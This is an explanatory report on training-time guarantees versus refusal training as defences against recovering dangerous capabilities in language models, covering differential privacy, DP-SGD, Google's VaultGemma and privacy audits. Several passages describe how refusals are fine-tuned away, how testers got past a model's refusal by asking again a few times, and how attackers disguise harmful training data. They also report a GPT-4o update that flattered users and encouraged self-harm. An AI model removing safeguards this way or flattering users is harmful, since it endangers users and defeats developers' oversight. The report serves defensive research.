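# Training-Time Guarantees and Behavioural Safeguards Against the Recovery of Dangerous Capabilities

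## What separates a guarantee made during training from a trained refusal?

Capability recovery means using prompts or further training to restore an ability that a safeguard had hidden in an AI model or removed from it. The concern is with dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice grow a pathogen or breaking into a company's network. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can limit what a model learns during training, or they can let it learn and afterwards train it to refuse certain requests.

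Training a model to refuse is a behavioural safeguard, which changes the model's responses without necessarily changing what it has learned. A training-time guarantee is a proved limit on how much specified training data can influence the finished model. Methods that limit what a model learns can provide such a guarantee in a few cases. The main one is differential privacy, a mathematical property that caps the influence of any single record on the result of a computation. Its inventors wanted to protect people whose details are in a database. It is an open question whether a similar guarantee is possible for a dangerous capability.

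### Pretraining, weights and refusals

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. They set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units, and together they determine what text the model produces in response to a user's input. During pretraining, an algorithm works through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model acquires most of its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, French or network security at this stage.

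Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology reports. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, or rewards it when it declines and penalises it when it complies. The adjustment is small compared with pretraining, and someone else can use the same technique to train the refusals away.

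Developers usually build a larger system around the model. It may include filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones without changing the model's weights.

### What a model can do and what it shows

A model that declines to explain how to culture a bacterium may lack the knowledge or may be withholding it, and the user sees the same reply either way. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) argue that a capability remains after alignment training (any training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends) and output filtering, because the weights still encode the relevant computations and some prompt may trigger them. This is right for refusals and filters, but the paper also counts removing harmful data before training as an alignment method. The argument fails there because the weights don't encode a computation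 the model never learned, so no prompt can trigger it.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses closely matched questions to compare a model's internal activity when it refuses out of ignorance and when it refuses for safety. The study found that the two kinds of refusal share one dominant internal pattern, although patterns taken from safety refusals carry over to refusals from ignorance more readily than the other way round. An inspector who finds the refusal pattern therefore still has to find out whether the model knows the answer.

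### Three levels of access

How much a safeguard is worth depends on what the adversary can access. At the lowest level of access, the adversary can only send queries, through a website or an API, to a model that runs on the developer's machines. Every safeguard can be used at this level. The model can refuse, filters can block, and staff can watch for abuse and ban accounts. The developer can also withdraw a faulty model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version.

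None of this is completely secure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites a competition in which attackers found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. It also reports that developers have made such attacks take far more work.

At the middle level, the adversary can fine-tune through a provider's service. Some companies let customers upload training examples and then use a private, modified version of the hosted model. The customer never sees the weights, but can change them and therefore change the refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's safety training this way. The provider can still inspect the uploaded examples, filter the modified model's output and close the account.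 Inspection can miss harmful training data because, as Casper and colleagues note, attackers can disguise it.

At the highest level, the adversary holds the weights. They don't need to steal them if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Companies often call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many of these releases leave out the training data or the full code. The weights alone are enough for fine-tuning. A person who runs the model at home can leave the filter out, and the developer can't see what happens there or recall the copies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

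Refusal training does stay in a model's weights when they are copied, but it is often easy to reverse, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusal simply by asking again a few times. Kimi K3, a stronger open model that British and American government institutes tested later, helped with offensive hacking without any pushback, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

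| Safeguard | Adversary sends queries | Adversary fine-tunes through a service | Adversary holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Can act | Can act | User can leave them out |
| Monitoring and bans | Can act | Can act | Developer sees nothing |
| Repair or withdrawal | Can act | Can act | Old copies stay in use |
| Refusal training | Acts, but clever prompts can get round it | Customer can train it away | User can train it away |
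| Limits on what the model learned | Hold, unless the adversary supplies the missing material | Same | Same |

These are levels of access, not skill. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe that one professional team can strip the safeguards from an open model and publish the result. An ordinary user then only has to download it. They conclude that a developer should judge an open model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it, since its good behaviour at release is weak evidence of that.

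This is why the choice between limiting knowledge and training refusals matters most for downloadable models. Four of the five approaches in the table fail or can fail once the weights are public. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in the field and argue that an adversary can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. They also reviewed the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data with safety in mind. Only one, for OpenAI's gpt-oss, included a test of what happens when someone deliberately retrains the model for harm, and none mentioned training designed to resist such tampering. Developers may have done safety work that they didn't report, but outsiders cannot check it.

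An ability that first appears in a closed model behind filters soon appears in an open model without them. AISI found that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones on hacking tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

### Proofs and failed attacks

A safeguard can be tested against particular attacks, or it can be shown to hold against every attack within a stated limit. If a locksmith spends an afternoon on a lock and cannot open it, the owner learns only that this locksmith failed with those tools in that time. An engineer who calculates that a floor will bear 500 kilograms has covered every load below that figure, whether it is a piano, a safe or six people, without having to try any of them.

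Most evidence about AI safeguards comes from teams that attack their own models, fail, and report the failure. The attack might have gone differently with another learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), more steps (rounds of adjustment), or other training examples, and there are too many combinations to test them all. Casper and colleagues write that inventors of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but when other researchers attack, the best defences applied after pretraining last for around several hundred steps. Examples and steps are different units, so the two figures do not give an exact ratio, but the defences clearly hold up less well when other researchers attack them.

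Testing with stronger attacks helps, up to a point. Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests, which only send inputs and read outputs, give a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound. They are right about the lower bound, but whether tampering gives an upper bound depends on the adversary's access. If testers who can alter the weights fail to bring out an ability, people who can only send queries will probably fail too, so for them the result is an estimate of an upper bound. For adversaries who hold the weights, it is another lower bound, because a better attack may extract more.

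A proof about training covers every attack of a stated class, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But it rests on assumptions, such as that the code did what the mathematics describes, just as an engineer's load limit assumes that the beams are sound. This is one reason researchers also attack models that come with a proof.

Such proofs are rare. The Singapore Consensus envisions numerical bounds on the likelihood of harmful behaviour, comparable to the standard assurances for jet engines and nuclear reactors. It concludes that current methods cannot provide such strong assurances for the most advanced models. Differential privacy can provide a bound because it makes a much narrower claim, which covers the influence of training data on the model but not whether the model will behave well.

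### The three parts of a guarantee

A usable guarantee has to specify what it protects, against whom, and by how much. *VaultGemma* (2025) specifies all three for Google's open-weight model of the same name, which has one billion parameters. The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). It holds against anyone, including a person who has downloaded the weights and has unlimited computing power. The level of protection is given by ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where ε limits how much one sequence can change the outcome of training and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit.

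The same team also tested the model by giving it the first 50 tokens of each of roughly a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50, exactly or nearly. They detected no memorised text. This result doesn't show whether a prompt of a different length, or another method of extracting text, would succeed, but the bound applies to those attacks too.

The guarantee is limited, however, because it counts copies of the same sequence in the training data as separate items, and the team's sampling could include a single document up to seven times. A secret that appears in many sequences therefore gets weaker protection than the headline figures. NIST, the US standards institute, has published guidelines for evaluating claims of this sort, and gives the example of a vendor who promises, without any number, that nobody will ever be able to re-identify a person in a database.

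All three parts are harder to fill in for a dangerous capability. The thing to be protected, for example, is an ability rather than a record, and it may draw on thousands of documents, most of them harmless by themselves. Casper and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge from training data that has passed a careful filter. One could define the protected item as a list of documents, which suits a proof but may miss the ability. One could instead define it as success at a dangerous task, which is what everybody cares about, but nobody can yet predict that success reliably from the contents of the training data.

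A guarantee against recovering a capability also cannot cover every possible adversary. Differential privacy can allow for an unlimited adversary because no amount of computing will reveal more of a record's influence than the bound permits. But an adversary who wants a capability can teach it to the model with new material. Fine-tuning may not even be necessary. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which a model without knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them well when given a text containing the answers. Anyone offering such a guarantee would have to specify limits on the adversary, including which data and which kinds of tampering are allowed.

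Researchers measure resistance to tampering in training steps, tokens, computing power or effort, with no agreed standard. Casper and colleagues point out that several thousand steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A proof that a model withstands 5,000 steps could therefore be correct but of no practical use. A comparison would probably be a better measure. The bound in differential privacy already compares training with a record to training without it. For a capability, the closest counterpart would compare the effort needed to recover it from the safeguarded model with the effort needed to teach it to a similar model that had never been trained on the material.

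## What does differential privacy promise, and how does training deliver it?

Suppose a hospital answers statistical questions about large groups of its patients but not about individuals. Someone who knows that Mr. X is a patient asks how many patients carry the sickle cell trait, and then how many patients not named X carry it. If the answers are 121 and 120, Mr. X carries the trait. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) uses this attack to show that restricting questions to large groups does not protect the individuals in them.

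The hospital can protect its patients by adding random error to each answer. Differential privacy is a way to state how much error is enough. The same idea applies to language models because a model's weights are computed from its training data, just as the hospital's answers are computed from patient records.

### The definition

In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, proposed comparing what a procedure does with two databases that differ in a single record. Call the databases D and D′, and call the procedure M. M has to involve some randomness. In today's notation, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every set S of possible outputs,

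Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr is the probability over M's random choices, since the data are fixed. S can be any outcome of interest, such as "the published count is above 120" or "the finished model completes this sentence with Mr. X's address". Leaving δ aside, one record can multiply an outcome's probability by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. Because D and D′ can swap places in the formula, one record can also divide that probability by at most e^ε. An ε of 0.1 allows a change of about 10%, and an ε of 2 allows a factor of about 7.4.

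The 2006 paper had no δ and called the property ε-indistinguishability. The present name comes from Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, and δ comes from Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006), in *Our Data, Ourselves*. They added δ so that they could use random errors drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. When two bell curves are slightly offset, their heights are similar near the centre, but the ratio between them grows without limit in the tails. No finite ε can therefore cover every outcome, so δ allows for outcomes in the tails.

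This allowance has to be tiny, and the usual advice is to keep δ below 1/n, where n is the number of records. A procedure that picks one record at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, because changing one record makes a difference only when that record is picked. Yet it exposes somebody every time it runs. Dwork and colleagues gave this example in their first paper to explain why they had rejected measures of average difference.

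The same paper worked out how much random error to add. Changing one record changes the hospital's count by at most 1, and this maximum change is called the sensitivity of the calculation. It is enough to draw the error from a Laplace distribution, with an average size equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. With ε = 0.1, the hospital's answer would be off by 10 on average, whether it had a thousand patients or ten million. That much error keeps the answer from exposing Mr. X, and a large hospital's count would still be accurate enough to be useful.

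Differential privacy is meant to preserve facts about the whole population. Dwork and Roth give the example of a study which finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premium may rise, but it would have risen whether or not he took part, so the study did not breach his privacy. Some leakage about individuals is unavoidable. Any two databases of n records are at most n single-record changes apart, so if ε were far smaller than 1/n, all databases of that size would produce nearly the same output, and people could learn almost nothing from it.

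### What ε means for an observer

The definition is easier to judge as a limit on what someone can find out. Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely, or odds of 1 to 1, that the developer trained on a certain record, and then examines the finished model. What they find multiplies those odds by the ratio of its probability if the record was used to its probability if it wasn't. Ignoring δ, differential privacy keeps this ratio between e^−ε and e^ε. With ε = 2, the odds can rise no higher than 7.4 to 1 (88%) and fall no lower than 1 to 7.4 (12%).

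| ε | Largest factor (e^ε) | Highest confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

The starting point matters a good deal. An observer who begins at 1% can get no higher than 7% with ε = 2.

Statisticians put the same limit in terms of a test between two hypotheses, "the record was in the data" and "it was not". *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) credits this reading to Wasserman and Zhou in 2010 and to Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*. The observer can make two mistakes: a false alarm (declaring an absent record present) or a miss (declaring a present record absent). The error rates must satisfy both of these inequalities:

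false alarms + e^ε × misses ≥ 1 − δ

e^ε × false alarms + misses ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 2, an observer whose false alarm and miss rates are equal must be wrong at least 12% of the time. If the observer tolerates only a 1% false alarm rate, they can detect at most 7.4% of the records that were in the data.

At ε = 5 or more, the limit on errors is close to zero, and *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) concludes that differential privacy cannot give strong guarantees there. A model trained with such a large ε has not been proved safe, but it may still leak very little. The limit has to hold against an observer who knows every other record in the database and has unlimited computing power, while real attackers know less and usually do worse.

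### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to make a model private by limiting each example's influence at each training step. The method is called DP-SGD because it modifies stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. The paper also explains why the more obvious method, adding random errors to the weights after normal training, fails. Nobody has a useful estimate of how much one example can change the final weights of a neural network, so the errors would have to allow for the worst case, and errors that large would ruin the model.

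Each step goes as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch of examples. Every example in the dataset has the same small chance of getting in, independently of the others.
2. For each example in the batch, it computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the model's error on that example. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of the batch, but DP-SGD needs them separately.
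3. It clips each gradient. The length of a gradient measures how hard the example pulls on the model. If the length exceeds a fixed limit C, the program scales the gradient down to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise to every number in the sum, and divides by the batch size. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
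5. It adjusts the weights using this noisy average.
6. It adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total. Training must stop before the total exceeds the permitted ε and δ.

The clipping limit C has the same role as sensitivity in the hospital example. Gradients have no natural maximum, so an unusual example could have a gradient a thousand times larger than the rest, and noise of any fixed size might fail to hide it. Once the program has clipped each example's gradient, no example can change the sum by more than C, so the developer knows how much noise to add.

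Clipping alone gives no privacy guarantee. Without noise, an observer who knew the other examples in the batch could calculate the update with and without the record and see which matched the actual update, as in the attack on Mr. X. Clipping may still reduce how much a model memorises, which is why *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tests models trained with clipping and no noise as a separate group. Any such reduction has to be measured, because clipping without noise gives no bound.

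The developer also has to choose C. If C is too small, the average of the clipped gradients may point in quite a different direction from the true average, but the noise grows with C. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

### Adding up the steps

The person asking about Mr. X needed two answers, and each one revealed something. Training a large model involves many thousands of steps, all of which may use the same record. Composition theorems are the rules for totalling the privacy loss. Under the simplest one, from *Our Data, Ourselves*, T steps that each satisfy the definition with ε and δ together satisfy it with T × ε and T × δ. By this rule, ten thousand steps at ε = 0.01 would add up to an ε of 100, which is far too large to be a useful guarantee.

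Two facts bring the total down. First, the noise sometimes makes a record look present and sometimes absent, so the evidence from different steps partly cancels out. If the developer accepts a small extra δ, the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, as Smith (2025) explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on privacy in statistics. Second, batches are chosen at random, so most steps don't use a given record, and the observer doesn't know which ones do. This effect is called privacy amplification by subsampling, and Steinke (2022) gives the proofs in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*.

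The ε we can prove for a training run depends heavily on how we add up the privacy loss across steps. Abadi and colleagues considered a run of 10,000 steps in which each example had a 1% chance of entering each batch, with a noise multiplier of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best general theorem of the time gave ε = 9.34, while their own method gave 1.26. It tracks the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities with and without the record, and it uses the particular shape of Gaussian noise instead of summarising each step by its ε and δ alone. For the observer who starts at 50%, the ceiling dropped from more than 99.9% to 78%. The training run and the model were the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the proof.

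So the ε that a developer publishes is an upper limit on the leakage, and the real figure may be lower. Another reason to expect this is that the calculation assumes an observer who sees the noisy update at every step, while someone who downloads the model sees only the final weights.

### What an adversary can do afterwards

For a model that anyone can download, the most important property of differential privacy is post-processing. The original ε and δ still hold whatever a person does with the output of a private procedure, as long as they don't go back to the protected data.

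To prove this, suppose an adversary questions the finished model, reads its weights, fine-tunes it or otherwise uses it. For any result the adversary might get, the models that would lead to it form a set of possible outputs of the training procedure, and the definition covers every such set. The probability of the result with the record is therefore at most e^ε times its probability without the record, plus δ. If the adversary's method involves chance, this bound holds for each possible random outcome, and so it holds on average too.

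This also applies during training. The developer can feed the noisy gradients into a more elaborate method of updating the weights without weakening the privacy guarantee, because that method never uses the raw data. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this with Adam, a popular method of this kind, in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*.

Suppose a developer trains a model with ε = 2 on a collection of text that includes a private letter, and an adversary then fine-tunes the model to make it reproduce the letter. If this would have worked by luck one time in a million without the letter in the collection, then with the letter included its probability of working is at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. This limit holds for any learning rate, any number of fine-tuning steps and any technique invented later. Refusal training offers no comparable guarantee, and an adversary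 with the weights may be able to remove it in a few hundred steps.

The condition about not going back to the protected data applies to the developer's original collection, but not to a copy the adversary already has. An adversary with a copy of the letter can fine-tune the model on it, and the model will learn it. The bound still holds, because the same fine-tuning would have taught the letter to a model that had never seen it. For privacy this is no loss, since the adversary already had the letter. If the developer trains on the original collection again, doing so with DP-SGD adds to the total ε, and doing so without it leaves no useful bound.

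The guarantee does not cover data added after private training. If a hospital fine-tunes a privately trained model on patient records using ordinary, non-private training, those records get no protection. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* studies this situation by adding new sensitive data to four models, one of which had private pretraining. Conversely, a company that uses DP-SGD only to fine-tune an ordinary model does not protect the much larger body of pretraining text. The *VaultGemma* report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

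### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is the main example of a language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Earlier that year, McKenna and colleagues wrote that the largest models trained with differential privacy had hundreds of millions of parameters. VaultGemma has one billion, and *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes it as the first model of that size trained from scratch with differential privacy.

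No larger privately pretrained model seems to have followed VaultGemma. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, from November 2026, still uses VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model. VaultGemma has a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and it performs about as well as ordinary models from five years before its release. Google has meanwhile been promoting the software behind it for a more modest purpose. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented the software as a way for companies to fine-tune models on their own data.

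The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, mostly English text from web pages, code and scientific articles, divided into about 12.7 billion records of 1,024 tokens each. Training took 100,000 steps with an average of 518,000 records per batch, so each record had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any given batch and was used in about four steps on average.

The noise multiplier was only 0.61, so the noise on each number in the sum was smaller than the largest contribution a single sequence could make. Against an observer who knew which batch a sequence would be in if it were used at all, that one step would have an ε of about 11 at VaultGemma's δ, which is almost no protection. The published guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for the whole run therefore depends heavily on the random choice of batches. Large batches help the model learn despite the noise, because the sum of the gradients grows with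 the number of sequences while the noise stays the same.

Google's δ for VaultGemma, 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, is slightly more than one divided by the number of sequences, which is a little too high by the usual advice. A procedure that published one random sequence in full could satisfy VaultGemma's stated ε and δ, but DP-SGD doesn't do this. Gaussian noise satisfies the definition for many pairs of ε and δ at once, so the same training run also has a guarantee with a smaller δ and a somewhat larger ε. It would have helped if Google had published several such pairs.

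The choice of record matters as much as the numbers. Google used sequences of 1,024 tokens because shorter sequences need less computing power, which left more for large batches. These sequences don't correspond to people or documents, since the software joined short documents to fill a sequence and split long ones across several. Repeated sequences count as separate records, so the text they share has less protection. When announcing *VaultGemma*, Google acknowledged that protecting each user as a whole would be better wherever the data can be matched to users.

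Google also says in the announcement that, in practice, if a fact appears in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", while if many sequences contain relevant information, the model will generally be able to provide it. The point about many sequences is right, and it matters a great deal for dangerous knowledge, which is seldom confined to a single passage. But the proof does not fully support the claim about a single sequence. With ε = 2, one sequence could still raise the chance of some revealing answer from 1% to 7.4%. The true effect may well be much smaller, since Google found no memorised text when it tested the model, but that is an experimental result and not part of the guarantee.

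The guarantee also depends on the software drawing its batches as the proof assumes. Abadi and colleagues assumed that each example enters a batch independently, but they note that programmers usually shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches because that is faster. Google's engineers also started with uniform batches, then switched to independent sampling to get the best guarantee for the least noise. Independent sampling produces batches of varying size, which are awkward for the hardware, so the program pads small batches with blanks and trims large ones, and the privacy calculation accounts for this. The calculation does not cover the tokeniser, the part of the model that splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary of 256,000 entries. Google made it for its earlier models, without differential privacy.

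## How is a privacy guarantee checked by experiment?

VaultGemma's ε of 2 was calculated for an algorithm, and the proof covers the released model only if the training program implemented that algorithm correctly. The calculation itself can also be wrong. Pillutla, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML*, point to several published algorithms whose inventors miscalculated the guarantee and claimed more privacy than the algorithms provided. The calculated bound can also be loose, in which case the model leaks much less than its published ε allows.

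A privacy audit tests a published ε by experiment. The auditor attacks the training procedure and calculates the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success. If this lower bound is above the published ε, the guarantee is false. If it is below, and the proof and code are correct, the true ε is between the two.

### A guarantee that turned out to be false

Stevens, Ngong and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, proposed a variant of DP-SGD that clips the signals inside each layer of a network instead of each example's finished gradient, and reported unusually high accuracy for very small values of ε. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited the published code at its most accurate setting, where the claimed values were ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵. With that ε, an observer who is initially 50% confident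 that a record was in the data can become at most 55% confident.

The auditors took a picture of a handwritten digit, gave it the wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 small models on a standard set of 60,000 digits, and another 100,000 on the same digits plus the altered picture. Then they measured each model's loss (the size of its error) on that picture. A model that has trained on a picture usually has a lower loss on it, so they guessed that a model had trained on the altered picture whenever its loss was below 2.64.

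This guess was right for 4,922 of the models trained on the picture and wrong for 174 of those trained without it. If ε were 0.21, the first number should have been at most about 23% larger than the second, apart from chance, but it was 28 times as large. After allowing generously for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79.

The cause was a single misplaced division. If a program clips each gradient to length C and then averages over a batch of 4,096 examples, one example can change the average by at most C/4,096, so a small amount of noise is enough to mask its effect. This program divided by 4,096 before clipping, so one example could change the result by as much as C, and the noise was 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other software. The inventors accepted the finding and began correcting the noise, but the correction makes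 the models considerably less accurate.

### From guesses to a bound

The altered picture was a canary, a marked example that an auditor puts into the training data to see whether it leaves a trace in the model. Guessing whether a particular record was in the training data is called membership inference. This is easier than recovering the record's contents, so if nobody can tell whether a model was trained on a letter, nobody can extract the letter from it either.

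The traditional audit has five steps:

1. The auditor trains many models with the canary and many without it, using fresh random numbers each time.
2. For each model, the auditor computes a score, such as the loss on the canary.
3. The auditor guesses "present" when the score passes a threshold, which they chose beforehand using other models.
4. They count how often the guess is "present" for models trained with the canary (the true positive rate, or TPR) and for models trained without it (the false positive rate, or FPR).
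5. They replace both rates with cautious confidence limits and convert them into a bound on ε.

The conversion follows from the definition of differential privacy. Take S to be the set of models for which the auditor guesses "present". The probability of landing in S is the TPR with the canary and the FPR without it, so the definition requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Rearranged, this is

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

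where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and guesses "present" for 330 of the first group and 36 of the second. The raw rates would give an ε of 2.2, but some of that may be due to chance. With 95% confidence, the TPR is at least 0.30 and the FPR is at most 0.05. If δ is 10⁻⁵, the lower bound on ε is ln(0.29999/0.05), or about 1.8. This would refute a published ε of 1. It would be compatible with a published ε of 4 but wouldn't confirm that value.

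Tramèr and colleagues point out that, without confidence limits, an attack with one correct detection and no false alarms would seem to prove that ε is infinite. With confidence limits, the number of models restricts how large an ε the audit can demonstrate. Even if the auditor guessed right for all 2,000 models, the FPR could still be as high as 0.0037, and the lower bound on ε would be only 5.6. Demonstrating an ε of 8 this way would take about 11,000 models of each kind. Pillutla and colleagues write that standard audits can require thousands to hundreds of thousands of models, which is infeasible when each model takes weeks to train.

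Auditors can detect smaller privacy violations with the same models if they know what kind of noise the algorithm uses. For Gaussian noise, the trade-off between false alarms and misses follows a known curve, and the auditor can use the whole curve instead of one point on it. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), this approach detected a violation when the claimed ε was 1.27 and the true ε was 1.57. Applying the (ε, δ) definition directly missed the violation even when the true ε was 2.17.

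### Auditing with a single training run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many canaries in a single training run instead of training many models. The auditor prepares, say, 5,000 canaries and flips a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor ranks the canaries by score, guesses "in" for the highest and "out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about those in the middle.

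If δ is zero, each guess can be right with a probability of at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). This is the same ceiling as for the observer who starts at 50%, and it is 88% when ε = 2. But the guesses aren't independent, because all the canaries influenced the same model. Researchers had tried this shortcut before without being able to justify it. Steinke and colleagues proved that, apart from a correction for δ, a large number of correct guesses is no more likely than it would be if the guesses were independent and each was right with the ceiling probability. If an auditor gets 98.2% of 10,000 guesses right, which is the ceiling for ε = 4, they can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 3.87.

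Real audits find much less. The table compares audits of the same type of image classifier, trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

| Proved ε | Audited ε, auditor sees every training step | Audited ε, auditor sees only the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 0.39 |

The middle column comes from a white-box audit by Steinke and colleagues, in which the auditor could see every noisy update and insert artificial gradients, rather than pictures, as canaries. Adding 5,000 canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76% at ε = 8.

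The right-hand column comes from Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*. In their black-box audit, the auditor could only add pictures to the training data and query the finished model. They adjusted the pixels of 1,000 canaries so that a model would have a low loss on the canaries it had trained on and a high loss on the others. Across four image collections, their best result at a proved ε of 8 was 1.48. That result used a different statistical method and a model that had first trained on public images.

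### Why audited values fall short

An audited value can be low because the model leaks little or because the audit is weak. In white-box audits, the reason is a weak audit. Steinke and colleagues note that earlier researchers had shown that the privacy calculation for DP-SGD is tight against an observer who sees every step, so a perfect audit would get close to the proved ε.

Black-box results are harder to interpret. The proof may greatly overstate what someone can learn from the finished model alone, since they have less to go on. But *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Cebere and colleagues, who inserted specially designed gradients and found that hiding the intermediate steps did not improve the guarantee. An ordinary record may still be much safer than one designed to be conspicuous. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat 0.39 as the true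 ε of a model with a proved ε of 8.

Some of the shortfall comes from the statistics of using a single run. Steinke and colleagues simulated 100,000 canaries whose scores contained only the coin flip and Gaussian noise. The true ε was 4.38, but the best bound they could get was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. Their proof covers every algorithm, including strange ones that occasionally expose many canaries at once. Allowing for such algorithms in effect multiplies δ by 100 or 1,000.

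*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) proves that a gap can remain even when δ is zero. It gives examples of procedures with an infinite ε for which a one-run auditor guesses little better than chance. One of them publishes a single random record in full. That record is completely exposed, but the auditor needs many guesses for statistical confidence and has no information about the other records. Another publishes the entire dataset, but only rarely, so a single run will probably miss it. This problem affects any audit with a limited number of runs.

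Keinan and colleagues' remaining example takes a list of ones and zeros and reveals only whether the number of ones is odd or even. An observer who knows every entry but one can work out the missing entry, but a one-run auditor can't, because coin flips decided all the entries and the auditor knows none of them. Keinan and colleagues call this problem interference and consider it the main obstacle to auditing DP-SGD, which adds the gradients of many examples together. In a small simulation with a proved ε of 2, they obtained a bound of 0.49 with one canary per weight and 0.62 with eight.

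Their remedy is to tell the auditor the right answer after each guess, which helps with later guesses. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) instead choose canaries that differ from one another, since similar canaries interfere most. These canaries gave higher leakage estimates than earlier designs and took as little as one-hundredth of the resources to make.

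### Better use of the same run

Other improvements change only the statistics. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) tested one-run audits on code that wrongly divides by the batch size before clipping. Its method detected the violation at every claimed ε, while the 2023 method detected it only when the claimed ε was small. Xiang and colleagues calculate how accurate an auditor's most confident guesses should be for a given type of noise. Earlier methods treated those guesses like any others. For plain Gaussian noise, Xiang and colleagues closed the gap between the audited and the true ε in a single run.

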